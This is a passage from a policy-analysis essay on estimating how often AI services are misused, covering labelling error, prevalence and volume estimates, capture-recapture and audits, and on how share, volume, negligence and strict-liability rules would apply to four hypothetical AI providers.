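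OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions and methods improved. Its announcement gives no sample size, margin of error or sensitivity for the detection system, so an outsider can't tell whether the 0.01% could be 0.005% or 0.02%.

Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where its chatbot Claude might undermine a user's grasp of reality or ability to make their own decisions. It found what it calls reality distortion in about one conversation in 1,300, or 0.08%, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. That would be more than 1,100 conversations, enough to make random sampling error small, but labelling error could be much larger. If the labeller wrongly flagged just one in 2,000 harmless conversations,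 more than half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms.

Anthropic uses a tool in which AI models summarise and group conversations so that staff do not have to read them. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run studies with the tool. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, which evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 coding sessions. Anthropic included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers (API customers send requests to the model from their own software). If 0.01% of conversations were harmful, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the estimated share would have a margin of error of roughly 40% of its value, even with no labelling mistakes.

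Companies tend to publish cases and counts of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. Calculating a share from either source would require a matching total for all use and an estimate of the misuse the company missed.

### Meta's "prevalence" and the dispute over it

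Meta has published prevalence figures for years, and they show how much the measured share of harmful content depends on labelling. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of roughly half. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave a similar explanation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributed another apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement and said that views of such content had not actually increased.

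If Meta is right, Instagram would have breached a legal threshold of 0.08% because its reviewers had improved. A company could also get back under the threshold by training its reviewers poorly. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which could change the figures again.

State attorneys general argued that Meta's prevalence figures misled the public even if the company had calculated them correctly. In a December 2025 filing quoted in MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments for 'addictive design' summary* (2025), they accused Meta of promoting prevalence while "suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view". The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified about public prevalence figures of around 0.05% for content such as bullying and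 self-harm. According to MLex (2026), he said the share of users who reported in internal surveys that content they saw had harmed their mental health was up to 100 times higher, particularly among those aged 13 to 15.

Both numbers can be accurate. A prevalence of 0.05% means that one view in 2,000 is of a violating post. If a teenager looks at 2,000 posts a week and the violating posts are spread at random, the teenager has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one that week. Surveys also pick up posts that upset people without breaking Meta's rules. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition quoted by Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Such surveys do have problems, since people forget things and disagree about what counts as harm. But a share of views doesn't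 measure how many people saw harmful posts, which many parents would want to know.

An average can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Jurors heard that Instagram's algorithms had shown teenagers content about eating disorders, suicide, bullying and similar subjects at a much higher rate than adults (MLex, 2026). If young teenagers account for 5% of all views and 0.5% of their views are of harmful content, the overall share can still be under 0.05%, provided everyone else's is low enough. Pinterest deals with this by recording each sampled item's views by country, part of the app and age of the content, so it can calculate a separate share for each.

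Meta replied that the states had no proof it had misled anyone. It then agreed to a proposed settlement worth up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never decided whether the prevalence figures were deceptive. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* had already noted that Facebook's own researchers estimated the company acted on only 3 to 5% of hate speech, while the company answered critics by pointing to low prevalence. The 3 to 5% is a share of hate speech, whereas prevalence is a share of everything people see, so a service can act on little of its hate speech and still report low prevalence.

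### Misuse that looks harmless

Even a careful reader with a perfect sample will miss harmful uses that look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who found American men through social media posts about golf and used ChatGPT to write engaging messages. A fraudster's request for a friendly note about golf looks the same as an honest user's. Other groups had ChatGPT write legal-style letters and invitations to consulting work, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*.

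The Rogan–Gladen correction does not solve this, because researchers usually measure sensitivity against the judgment of human experts who have read the same conversations. If the experts can't recognize the golf message as part of a fraud, they will label it harmless, and a labeller that does the same will be counted as correct. Suppose half of all harmful uses look innocent to everyone. A labeller that catches 90% of the recognizable ones then catches only 45% of the total, so a true share of 0.01% produces a corrected estimate of about 0.005%, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

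Reading whole conversations or an account's full history helps somewhat in identifying harmful use. OpenAI has found that signs of danger can be spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. One message about golf means little, but an account that writes 300 of them to different men would look suspicious. A fraudster can hide this pattern by using many accounts or several companies' models.

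Readers can also disagree about the same evidence. A security engineer and a thief may both ask C for a program that tests stolen passwords, and a novelist and a poisoner may ask B the same question about a drug. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's answers to people in distress were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. Users' intentions are probably harder to judge than answers. A study should therefore report at least two shares, one that includes only clear misuse and another that adds the doubtful cases. Waterman's LimeWire study similarly separated confirmed infringement from files that were "highly likely" to infringe.

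### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor who receives only a final percentage can't check any of these choices. The auditor needs at least a complete count of the provider's traffic, including business and API customers, and a record of how the provider selected its sample. Pinterest keeps the sampled items, their weights, the AI's labels, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy that produced those labels. With such records, an auditor could recalculate the estimate and tell whether a change in the share came from users or from new labelling rules.

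The auditor also needs people who can read some of the original conversations, including ones the labeller did not flag. The sample they check must resemble the provider's real traffic, because a labeller tested on textbook phishing letters may do much worse on golf messages. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the correction depends on the sample being representative and large enough to estimate both error rates.

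To learn about misuse that looks harmless, the auditor could start from known crimes. If police had identified 200 frauds in which the offender used B, the auditor could look up those conversations and count how many the labeller had flagged. The result would be skewed towards criminals who get caught, but it would test the labeller against real harm instead of another reader's opinion. This check would require access to account records as well as text, and that access would also let the auditor calculate the shares of accounts and revenue linked to harmful use.

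Meta's proposed settlement provides for much of this access. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that an independent auditor could see the company's raw data, systems and internal documents and speak to its staff to check whether Meta was carrying out the settlement. The auditor could take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, objected that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents could not judge the figures for themselves.

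Auditing an AI provider raises a harder privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on Instagram. Anthropic's pilot suggests that outsiders can choose the questions without reading the conversations, but then they have to rely on an AI's labels for the conversations. A court could let a few auditors, bound to secrecy, read a small random sample with names removed. Without names, it is harder to connect a conversation with a crime, so someone at the provider would have to keep a record of which user had each conversation.

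None of these methods would work for Provider D, which has no record of how people use its open-weight model. Companies that host the model for customers could let an auditor sample their traffic, but the sample would miss everyone who runs the model on their own computer. People who want to hide their use have good reason to run it that way.

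## Measuring the volume of harmful use

There are two ways to work out how many harmful uses a service had in a month. One is to multiply the service's total traffic by the estimated share that is harmful. The other is to count the cases that somebody has found and confirmed. The two results can easily differ by a factor of ten.

### Multiplying the share by the traffic

Provider B, the general assistant, handles 10 billion requests a month. If 0.001% of them are harmful, that is 100,000 harmful uses a month. A provider usually knows its traffic almost exactly, so nearly all the error in the total comes from estimating the share. If a researcher estimates the share at 0.002% instead, the estimated total doubles to 200,000, even though actual misuse has not changed.

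A small error can easily double an estimate this low. Suppose the researcher labels a random sample of a million requests and finds ten harmful ones. Each adds 10,000 to the estimated total, which comes to 100,000. Chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48,000 to 184,000. If the labeller also wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000, the sample will contain about ten false alarms, and the estimate will rise to 200,000. Under a rule that fined B $100 for each harmful use, the false alarms would cost it an extra $10 million a month.

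The share of harmful use and the total traffic must also cover the same customers, so a researcher can't multiply a share measured on consumer accounts by traffic that includes business customers.

### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside group, used this method in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) to estimate how many sexualized images Grok posted on X from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. Software classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, and the Center scaled this up to a total of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

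On those counts, the 95% margin of error from random sampling is about 31,000 images, or 1%, for the main total. It is about 4,500, or 19%, for the images of children, because that estimate depends on only 101 images.

Labelling mistakes could cause an error in either direction about ten times as large as the sampling error. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for its software. This score combines the proportion of flagged images that really were sexualized with the proportion of sexualized images that the software flagged. If both were 95%, the false alarms and misses would cancel out. But the software could get the same score by catching every sexualized image and wrongly flagging some others, in which case the true total would be 2.7 million. It could also get that score by raising no false alarms but missing some sexualized images, in which case the true total would be 3.3 million.

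The estimated volume also depends on what is counted, as two other estimates show. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson used two AI models to find sexualized images of women and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted people in "minimal attire".

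| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | people in minimal attire | 53% |

Conger and colleagues examined 26 times as many images as the Center, but their total was 1.8 million, compared with the Center's 3 million. They covered nine days instead of eleven, but most of the gap is probably because they counted only images of women and used a conservative method, so a larger sample would not have closed it.

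Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok posted the images publicly. People could also make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website, and Conger and colleagues noted that X's January restrictions did not apply there. The estimate of three million is therefore too low for all sexualized images made with Grok, though it includes an unknown number of lawful ones.

xAI answered a reporter's question about the Center's estimate with an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over the images. X responded that people who used Grok to make sexual images of minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These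 Child Sex Allegations*.

### What goes wrong when people count cases

Suppose B's staff confirm 12,000 harmful requests in a month when the true number is 100,000. If they are right about each one, their count is a lower limit. If a law covered providers with more than 10,000 harmful uses a month, B's count would be enough to show that the law covered B. But a provider with 3,000 confirmed cases could not use its count to show that it was below the threshold.

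Even the lower limit can be too high if staff count the same thing twice. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. OpenAI warns that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content. xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and after NCMEC asked for more detail, it resubmitted reports for 28,255 users, according to a letter to the Senate from its executive Fernández (2026). If those users account for all the 2025 reports, xAI filed nearly five per user. There may be fewer offenders than users, since one person can open several accounts. Files are also reported more than once. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the images that companies sent that year were unique.

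One crime can also involve many requests or several providers. A fraudster who asks Provider B for 40 drafts of a letter makes 40 harmful requests but may commit only one fraud. If the fraudster then has Provider C's coding service build a fake bank website, B and C can each correctly report one case, and a regulator who adds up their reports will count the same fraud twice.

Some reported cases are failed attempts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) breaks down the 2025 reports to NCMEC linked to generative AI. Over 7,000 were about users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, over 30,000 about users who tried to make it by uploading a file and writing a prompt, and over 145,000 about users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file without a written prompt. Another 133,000 gave too little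 information to tell how AI was used. Failed attempts do not belong in a count of harmful uses, though the police have good reason to want them reported.

Harm that would have happened anyway is harder to allow for. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 scam e-mails a month and usually fools 50 people. When it starts using B's model to write the e-mails, it fools 80. All 80 victims received an e-mail that B's model wrote, but if nothing else changed, only 30 of them lost money because of B. If Provider D's open-weight model would have written equally good e-mails for free, those 30 would have lost their money even without B.

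### Estimating what two lists missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many in the next catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of cases.

Suppose B's safety team lists 600 frauds in which the offender used B last year. The police work separately from victims' complaints and list 200. Forty frauds are on both lists, so B's team found 20% of the frauds that the police knew about. If it also found 20% of all the frauds, its 600 cases are a fifth of the total. The formula is:

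total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both lists

This gives 600 × 200 ÷ 40, or 3,000 frauds.

| | On the police list | Not on the police list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On B's list | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Not on B's list | 160 | 2,240 | 2,400 |
| Total | 200 | 2,800 | 3,000 |

The two lists contain 760 different frauds, and an estimated 2,240 more appear on neither, for a total of about 3,000. Because only 40 frauds appear on both lists, chance alone gives that total a 95% range of roughly 2,300 to 3,900.

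The method assumes that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If B had tipped off the police about another 40 of the police's 200 cases, the overlap would be 80 and the estimate would drop to 1,500. Child abuse cases often have this problem, because companies must report to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. The estimate is too high when the lists cover different kinds of cases. If B's software mostly catches mass e-mail scams while the police mostly hear from victims of romance fraud, the lists might share only ten cases, and the estimate would be 12,000.

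Investigators must also recognize when two records describe the same fraud. The police may have the victim's name and a bank account, while B has an e-mail address and a conversation. If investigators miss half of the 40 matches, the estimate doubles to 6,000. The two lists must also cover the same period and the same kinds of fraud.

Some offenders, such as fraudsters who write innocent-looking messages to victims too ashamed to complain, have almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate will be too low. A third list, perhaps from banks, would let a statistician test for some of these problems, but it would not help with frauds that nobody could detect.

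NCMEC has made a cruder comparison, using reports of groups that coerce children into harming themselves. It found that the gaming company Roblox filed very few such reports compared with the number the public filed about Roblox, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That suggests Roblox was missing cases or failing to report them. Estimating how many cases both Roblox and the public missed would require matching individual reports.

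### Looking less and finding less

If B dismissed half of its safety team, its confirmed cases might fall from 12,000 a month to 6,000 while misuse stayed the same or grew. Under a law that charged B for each confirmed case, B would then pay less because of the dismissals. The duty to report child abuse material has a similar weakness, since companies must report the material they become aware of but do not have to search for it.

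For the same reason, a rising count can mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 80 times as many. The company attributed the increase to extra capacity to review reports, new products that allowed image uploads and a growing number of users, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, but if reports had grown at the same rate, there would have been only about 4,000. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the rest came from image uploads, better detection or more offenders.

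xAI's reports are just as ambiguous. It filed more than 127,000 by 22 April 2026, about three times its daily rate in 2025, according to Fernández. Grok's flood of undressed images came in those months, so misuse may well have risen. But xAI was also rebuilding its reporting tools. A count can fall for similar reasons. Roblox plans to change its reporting threshold to send fewer reports that the police cannot use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

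Reports to NCMEC linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, of which Amazon sent 1.1 million. Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train its models and reporting apparent matches with known images of real children. News coverage wrongly described the figures for the first half of 2025 as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the AI-linked reports in that half-year involved no AI-generated abuse material. Amazon also said it had deliberately set its scanner to over-flag, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

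Amazon made by far the most reports of any AI company in 2025, but nearly all of them came from checking its own training data and had nothing to do with its customers. A volume standard that counted reports would therefore have penalized Amazon for checking its data. Amazon's conduct still had faults, since none of its 1.1 million reports contained information that the police could act on.

Bans are even harder to interpret, because companies ban people for many reasons. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the next six months, when it gave breaches of its usage policy as the reason. It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, but by then it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the increase may therefore come from the added reasons.

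In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The wider grounds don't explain this increase, because the stated grounds were the same in both periods. The total does not separate ransomware gangs from people who signed up in unsupported countries, or show whether 1,000 accounts belonged to one person or 1,000 people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%, compared with about 3% a year earlier. It may have been making more mistakes or reviewing appeals more generously.

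Threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have stopped, contain far fewer cases but much more detail. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 67.3% had used AI to help write malware, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026). Those 832 accounts equal less than 0.06% of the number Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone. The study is good evidence of how some attackers use Claude, but not of how many attackers there are.

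An auditor can plant test requests to find out whether a rise in confirmed cases comes from more misuse or better detection. Suppose the auditor secretly sends B 200 fraudulent requests and B's staff find 24 of them, or 12%. Dividing their 12,000 confirmed cases by 12% gives an estimated 100,000 cases in total. A year later the staff confirm 24,000 cases, but they also find 48 of 200 planted requests, or 24%. The estimated total is still 100,000, so the whole increase came from better detection. The test works only if the planted requests are about as hard to spot as real ones, and auditors may be less skilled than criminals at disguising them.

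### Counting downloads, listings and incidents

Nobody can use either method for Provider D's open-weight model, so outsiders count other things instead.

Downloads are the easiest to count, but they measure copying rather than use. One person may download D's model and never run it, while another builds an undressing website on it that serves a million customers. People can also share copies without using the site that counts downloads.

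In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) used downloads only to choose ten popular families of open-weight video models. They then searched for each family's name in online communities, only some of which share sexual material. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most had no way to count search results, so they settled on six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. The table gives three families' shares of the total search results for all ten.

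| Model family | Reddit, non-sexual | Reddit, sexual | Civitai and archive, non-sexual | Civitai and archive, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |

Wan 2.x has a larger share of the sexual results than of the non-sexual ones on both sites, which is fair evidence that people who make sexual videos favour it. The results for the other two families differ between the sites. LTX-Video barely appears in the sexual forums on Reddit, but on Civitai its share of the sexual results is more than twice its share of the non-sexual ones.

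These percentages don't measure how much of a model's use is harmful. Wan could account for 62% of the sexual listings even if only 1% of the people who run it make sexual videos. The study also uses sexual content as a proxy for abuse, although many sexual videos don't depict real people. Listings like these could help a plaintiff show that a developer should have known how people were using its models, but they don't show how many victims there were.

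Even a complete count of harmful images would not show how many came from D's model, because it is seldom possible to tell from an image which model made it. The available counts are also incomplete. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child abuse material, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. Both figures are minimums, and they depend on where the charity's analysts looked.

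Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three of them and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They counted each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident. Under that rule, Grok's millions of images could count as a single incident, the same as one chatbot telling one student to die. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of volume, though the records show what kinds of harm have occurred.

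The three databases are not independent, because a story that many newspapers cover is likely to enter all of them, so their overlap can't support a reliable capture-recapture estimate. AI companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with company filings. A fraud that costs a pensioner $900 rarely makes the news, so people could use D's model for thousands of such frauds without one appearing in any database.

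## Writing the rule and testing it on four providers

Anyone drafting a law on AI misuse has to decide what legal effect a high number of harmful uses should have. It could make the provider liable, require it to run better controls, or have no effect. Five rules cover most of the possibilities. All five use monthly request counts, and the thresholds are invented.

1. The share rule makes a provider liable if more than 10% of its uses are harmful.
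2. The volume rule makes a provider liable if it has more than 50,000 harmful uses.
3. The controls rule makes a provider liable if it lacked adequate systems to find and stop harmful use.
4. The payment rule makes a provider pay for every harm that a victim can prove, however careful it was.
5. The combined rule uses a high share to identify tools built for harm and a high volume to trigger duties. A provider that fails in those duties is liable for the resulting harm.

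"Primary purpose" laws come closest to the share rule, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which can add up a year's deaths, comes closest to the volume rule. Congress has been considering versions of the controls rule. In September 2026 senators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

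Two other proposals are closer to the payment rule. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would do the same for chatbot providers, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). But the New Jersey bill requires providers to prevent injury "to a user". A pensioner who loses money to a fraudster's letter written by Provider B's assistant is not B's user, so the bill might not help the typical victim of misuse.

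| Rule | A, undressing-image app | B, general assistant | C, specialist coding service | D, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 10% | liable (80%) | not liable (0.001%) | not liable (2%) | nobody can tell |
| Volume above 50,000 | liable (80,000) | liable (100,000) | not liable (20,000) | nobody can tell |
| Inadequate controls | probably liable | depends on its controls | depends on its controls | depends on its precautions before release |
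| Payment for proven harm | pays | pays | pays | pays if a victim can trace the harm to its model |
| Combined, with the same thresholds | liable as a tool built for harm | has duties, and is liable if it fails in them | has no duties | nobody can tell |

The share rule makes only A liable. B and C together have 120,000 harmful uses a month, more than A has, but neither is liable for them. The volume rule covers A and B but not C, although C's share of harmful use is 2,000 times B's. It also makes B liable no matter how good its filters are.

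Nobody can apply either rule to D. Since the person suing normally has to prove the case, D would escape liability. A law that instead presumed heavy misuse would make it risky to release any open-weight model, including one that people use almost entirely for research.

The controls rule would probably make A liable, because adequate controls for an undressing app would have to require proof that the person in the photograph consents, and most of A's customers could not supply it. D cannot monitor anyone, so a court would have to look at what it did before release. Ramakrishnan describes possible precautions, such as releasing a model in stages so that the people who run vital computer systems can fix weaknesses before criminals get the model.

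### Getting under the line

A's owner can escape the share rule without preventing any harm. If the owner adds a harmless photo filter that people use 900,000 times a month, the app has a million monthly uses, of which 80,000 are still harmful, and the harmful share falls from 80% to 8%. Complying by blocking harmful requests would be much harder. With only 20,000 harmless uses, the owner would have to block 97% of the harmful ones, leaving about 2,200, to bring the share down to 10%.

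Splitting the company helps the owner under the volume rule, although adding a filter doesn't. If the owner divides the customers equally between two companies, each has 40,000 harmful uses and neither crosses the volume threshold. An owner who also added the filter would escape both rules, because each company would have 40,000 harmful uses out of 500,000.

A legislature could respond by counting companies under common control together and measuring the share separately for each feature. But a feature is hard to define. Suppose people ask B for 400,000 letters a month in the name of a bank, and 60,000 of them are for fraud. If "bank letters" is a feature, its share is 15%, and B would count as supplying a tool built for harm. The law could avoid this by counting only features that the provider builds or advertises separately. That would cover A's undressing button, but the owner could replace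 the button with a text box and let users type the request. A court would still need other evidence of what the owner intended, such as the app's advertisements.

A fixed line also gives a provider below it no reason to improve. If A blocked half of its harmful requests, it could keep making 40,000 fake nudes a month and owe nothing under the volume rule.

The other rules also have loopholes. Under the controls rule, a provider can write impressive policies and buy a filter that nobody updates. It can also report little misuse because it hardly looks for any. Under the payment rule, A's owner can take the profits out of the company every month and leave nothing for victims to collect.

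### What it costs to stop one harmful use

*Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Shavell (1980), analyzes how the choice of rule affects both how much care people take and how much of an activity they do. The truck driver's scenic detour illustrates this distinction. In the paper's taxi example, drivers who take due care under negligence do not pay for injuries to the pedestrians they still occasionally hit. Competition therefore keeps fares down to the cost of running the taxis, and people take more rides than they would if fares covered the injuries. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of accidents and people take fewer rides.

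Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, puts this in a formula. If someone does something z times, spends x on care each time, and has a probability p(x) of causing a loss of h each time, the total cost is:

total cost = z × (x + p(x) × h)

Strict liability makes the injurer bear all of this. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care bears only z × x, and so does too much of the activity. For an AI provider, z is the number of requests, p is the share of harmful use, and z × p is the volume of harmful use.

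Suppose that screening costs $0.0005 a request and stops half of all harmful uses. These are invented figures, and real filters will vary.

| Provider | Monthly cost of screening | Harmful uses stopped | Cost of stopping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 40,000 | about $0.001 |
| B | $5 million | 50,000 | $100 |
| C | $500 | 10,000 | $0.05 |

The cost of stopping one harmful use is the screening cost per request divided by the share of requests that are harmful and by the fraction of those that screening stops. For C, this is $0.0005 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or $0.05. Total traffic doesn't affect the result, so this cost depends on the share, while the volume of harmful use determines how many screening can stop in total. Screening at A and C together stops as many harmful uses as screening at B, and costs $550 instead of $5 million. But once A and C are screening, B is the only provider where screening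 could still stop a large number.

Whether B should spend $100 to stop one harmful use depends on how much damage that use would cause. If the average loss is $1,000, B's $5 million of screening prevents $50 million of losses, and a court applying the controls rule could reasonably call B careless for not spending it. If the average loss is $20, the screening costs more than the losses it prevents.

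The payment rule might not make B screen even when screening is worthwhile. Suppose the average loss is $1,000 but only one victim in 20 can prove that B's assistant was involved. B then pays $5 million a month in compensation. Screening would halve that bill but cost $5 million, so B would save money by not screening. B has a financial reason to screen only if more than one victim in ten can prove a claim. For C, one in 20,000 is enough. A court could correct for this by multiplying each award, but it would need to know how many victims never sue.

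Shavell's point about activity also applies very differently to each provider. If every victim could prove a $1,000 loss, the payment rule would cost A an average of $800 a request, C $20 and B one cent. Hardly anyone would pay $800 for a fake nude, so A would close, which is the right result. At B, honest users would pay nearly all of the extra cent, and a fraudster who makes thousands of dollars from a letter would not notice it. Nearly all of B's requests carry no risk, unlike extra miles of driving, which all carry some. If higher prices reduced everyone's use equally, B's users would give up 100,000 requests for each harmful one prevented, C's users 50, and A's little more than one.

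### The case for liability that grows with harm

Courts need much less information to apply strict liability, which gives its supporters an argument that doesn't depend on prices. As Shavell explains, a court using strict liability only has to observe the harm, while a court using negligence also has to work out the best level of care and find out what the defendant did. Under negligence, courts will miss some precautions altogether, such as how often a driver checked the mirror, and they would have similar trouble judging how thoroughly an AI company's staff searched for ways around a filter. Under strict liability, the company pays for all harm, so it has a reason to take even the precautions that nobody else can see.

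There is also an old argument from fairness. Ramakrishnan quotes an 1880 English judgment that if a dangerous machine's profits cannot cover the damage it does, the machine is "mischievous to the public" and should no longer be used. On this view, B's victims should not have to subsidize a cheap assistant for everyone else.

American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should not require the activity to be uncommon. Here, that requirement would oddly protect B from strict liability because B is popular. A dangerous model might count as uncommon if only a few laboratories offered it, but not once many companies sold similar models.

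Besides arguing that developers collect only part of the benefits their models bring, Ramakrishnan replies that general-purpose models are hard to insure. The maker of a model that only steers cars can list most of the ways it might hurt someone, but a general assistant can contribute to fraud, poisoning, stalking and thousands of other harms, which an insurer can't easily price. He also thinks strict liability would blame the wrong party in some cases. He doubts, for example, that any court would or should make the original developer pay if a university carelessly retrained a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient got the wrong diagnosis.

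Shavell showed that when both injurers and victims affect the risk, neither strict liability nor negligence leads both of them to choose the right amount of activity. That hardly matters for A, since a woman whose classmate makes a fake nude from her photograph could have done little to prevent it. It matters more for phishing, where people and their banks can also check before they pay. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for A than for B, at least if most of B's misuse is fraud.

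### The case for negligence

Under negligence, a court can weigh how much a precaution would have burdened lawful users as well as the provider. Ramakrishnan argues that this matters even more as dangerous abilities spread. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. Releasing it openly might help the defenders more, and a court applying negligence can take that into account. Judges can also dismiss weak categories of claim early by holding that the defendant owed no duty, so a provider does not have to defend every case before a jury.

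The main difficulty is deciding what reasonable care means. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that the standard works less well where experts disagree, and that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have not settled the matter. He suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers by the profession's actual customs, as they judge doctors. That standard would be easier to apply but less demanding. If none of B's competitors screened requests, B could cite their practice in its defense, whereas under ordinary reasonable care a court could find the whole industry careless.

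Ordinary negligence law is also poorly suited to the most common injuries from misuse. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, as Choi explains, and are reluctant to compensate emotional distress without some physical injury, although they have relaxed that rule somewhat. A phishing victim has usually lost only money, and the victim of a fake nude may have suffered great distress but no physical harm. A statute adopting a controls rule would need to state that both can claim.

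Ramakrishnan would extend negligence to cover more economic and emotional injuries. He would also make it easier for victims to prove carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a suicide. The second change would help less with misuse, because a model that writes a convincing letter for a fraudster arguably hasn't malfunctioned.

He also admits that the threat of lawsuits discourages a company from investigating how people misuse its model, because the investigation creates records that plaintiffs can use against it. Strict liability would only partly solve this, since proof that a company knew of a danger can still lead a jury to award punitive damages. He proposes regulation that requires companies to investigate, with government inspectors or independent experts to check that they do.

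### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply

A third approach puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom economists call the least-cost avoider. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* that the provider is not always that party, even though only the provider can change the model. He was criticizing a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A stockbroking firm already has a compliance department, and even an individual can usually get legal advice about one planned transaction for less than a provider would spend guarding against every possible violation.

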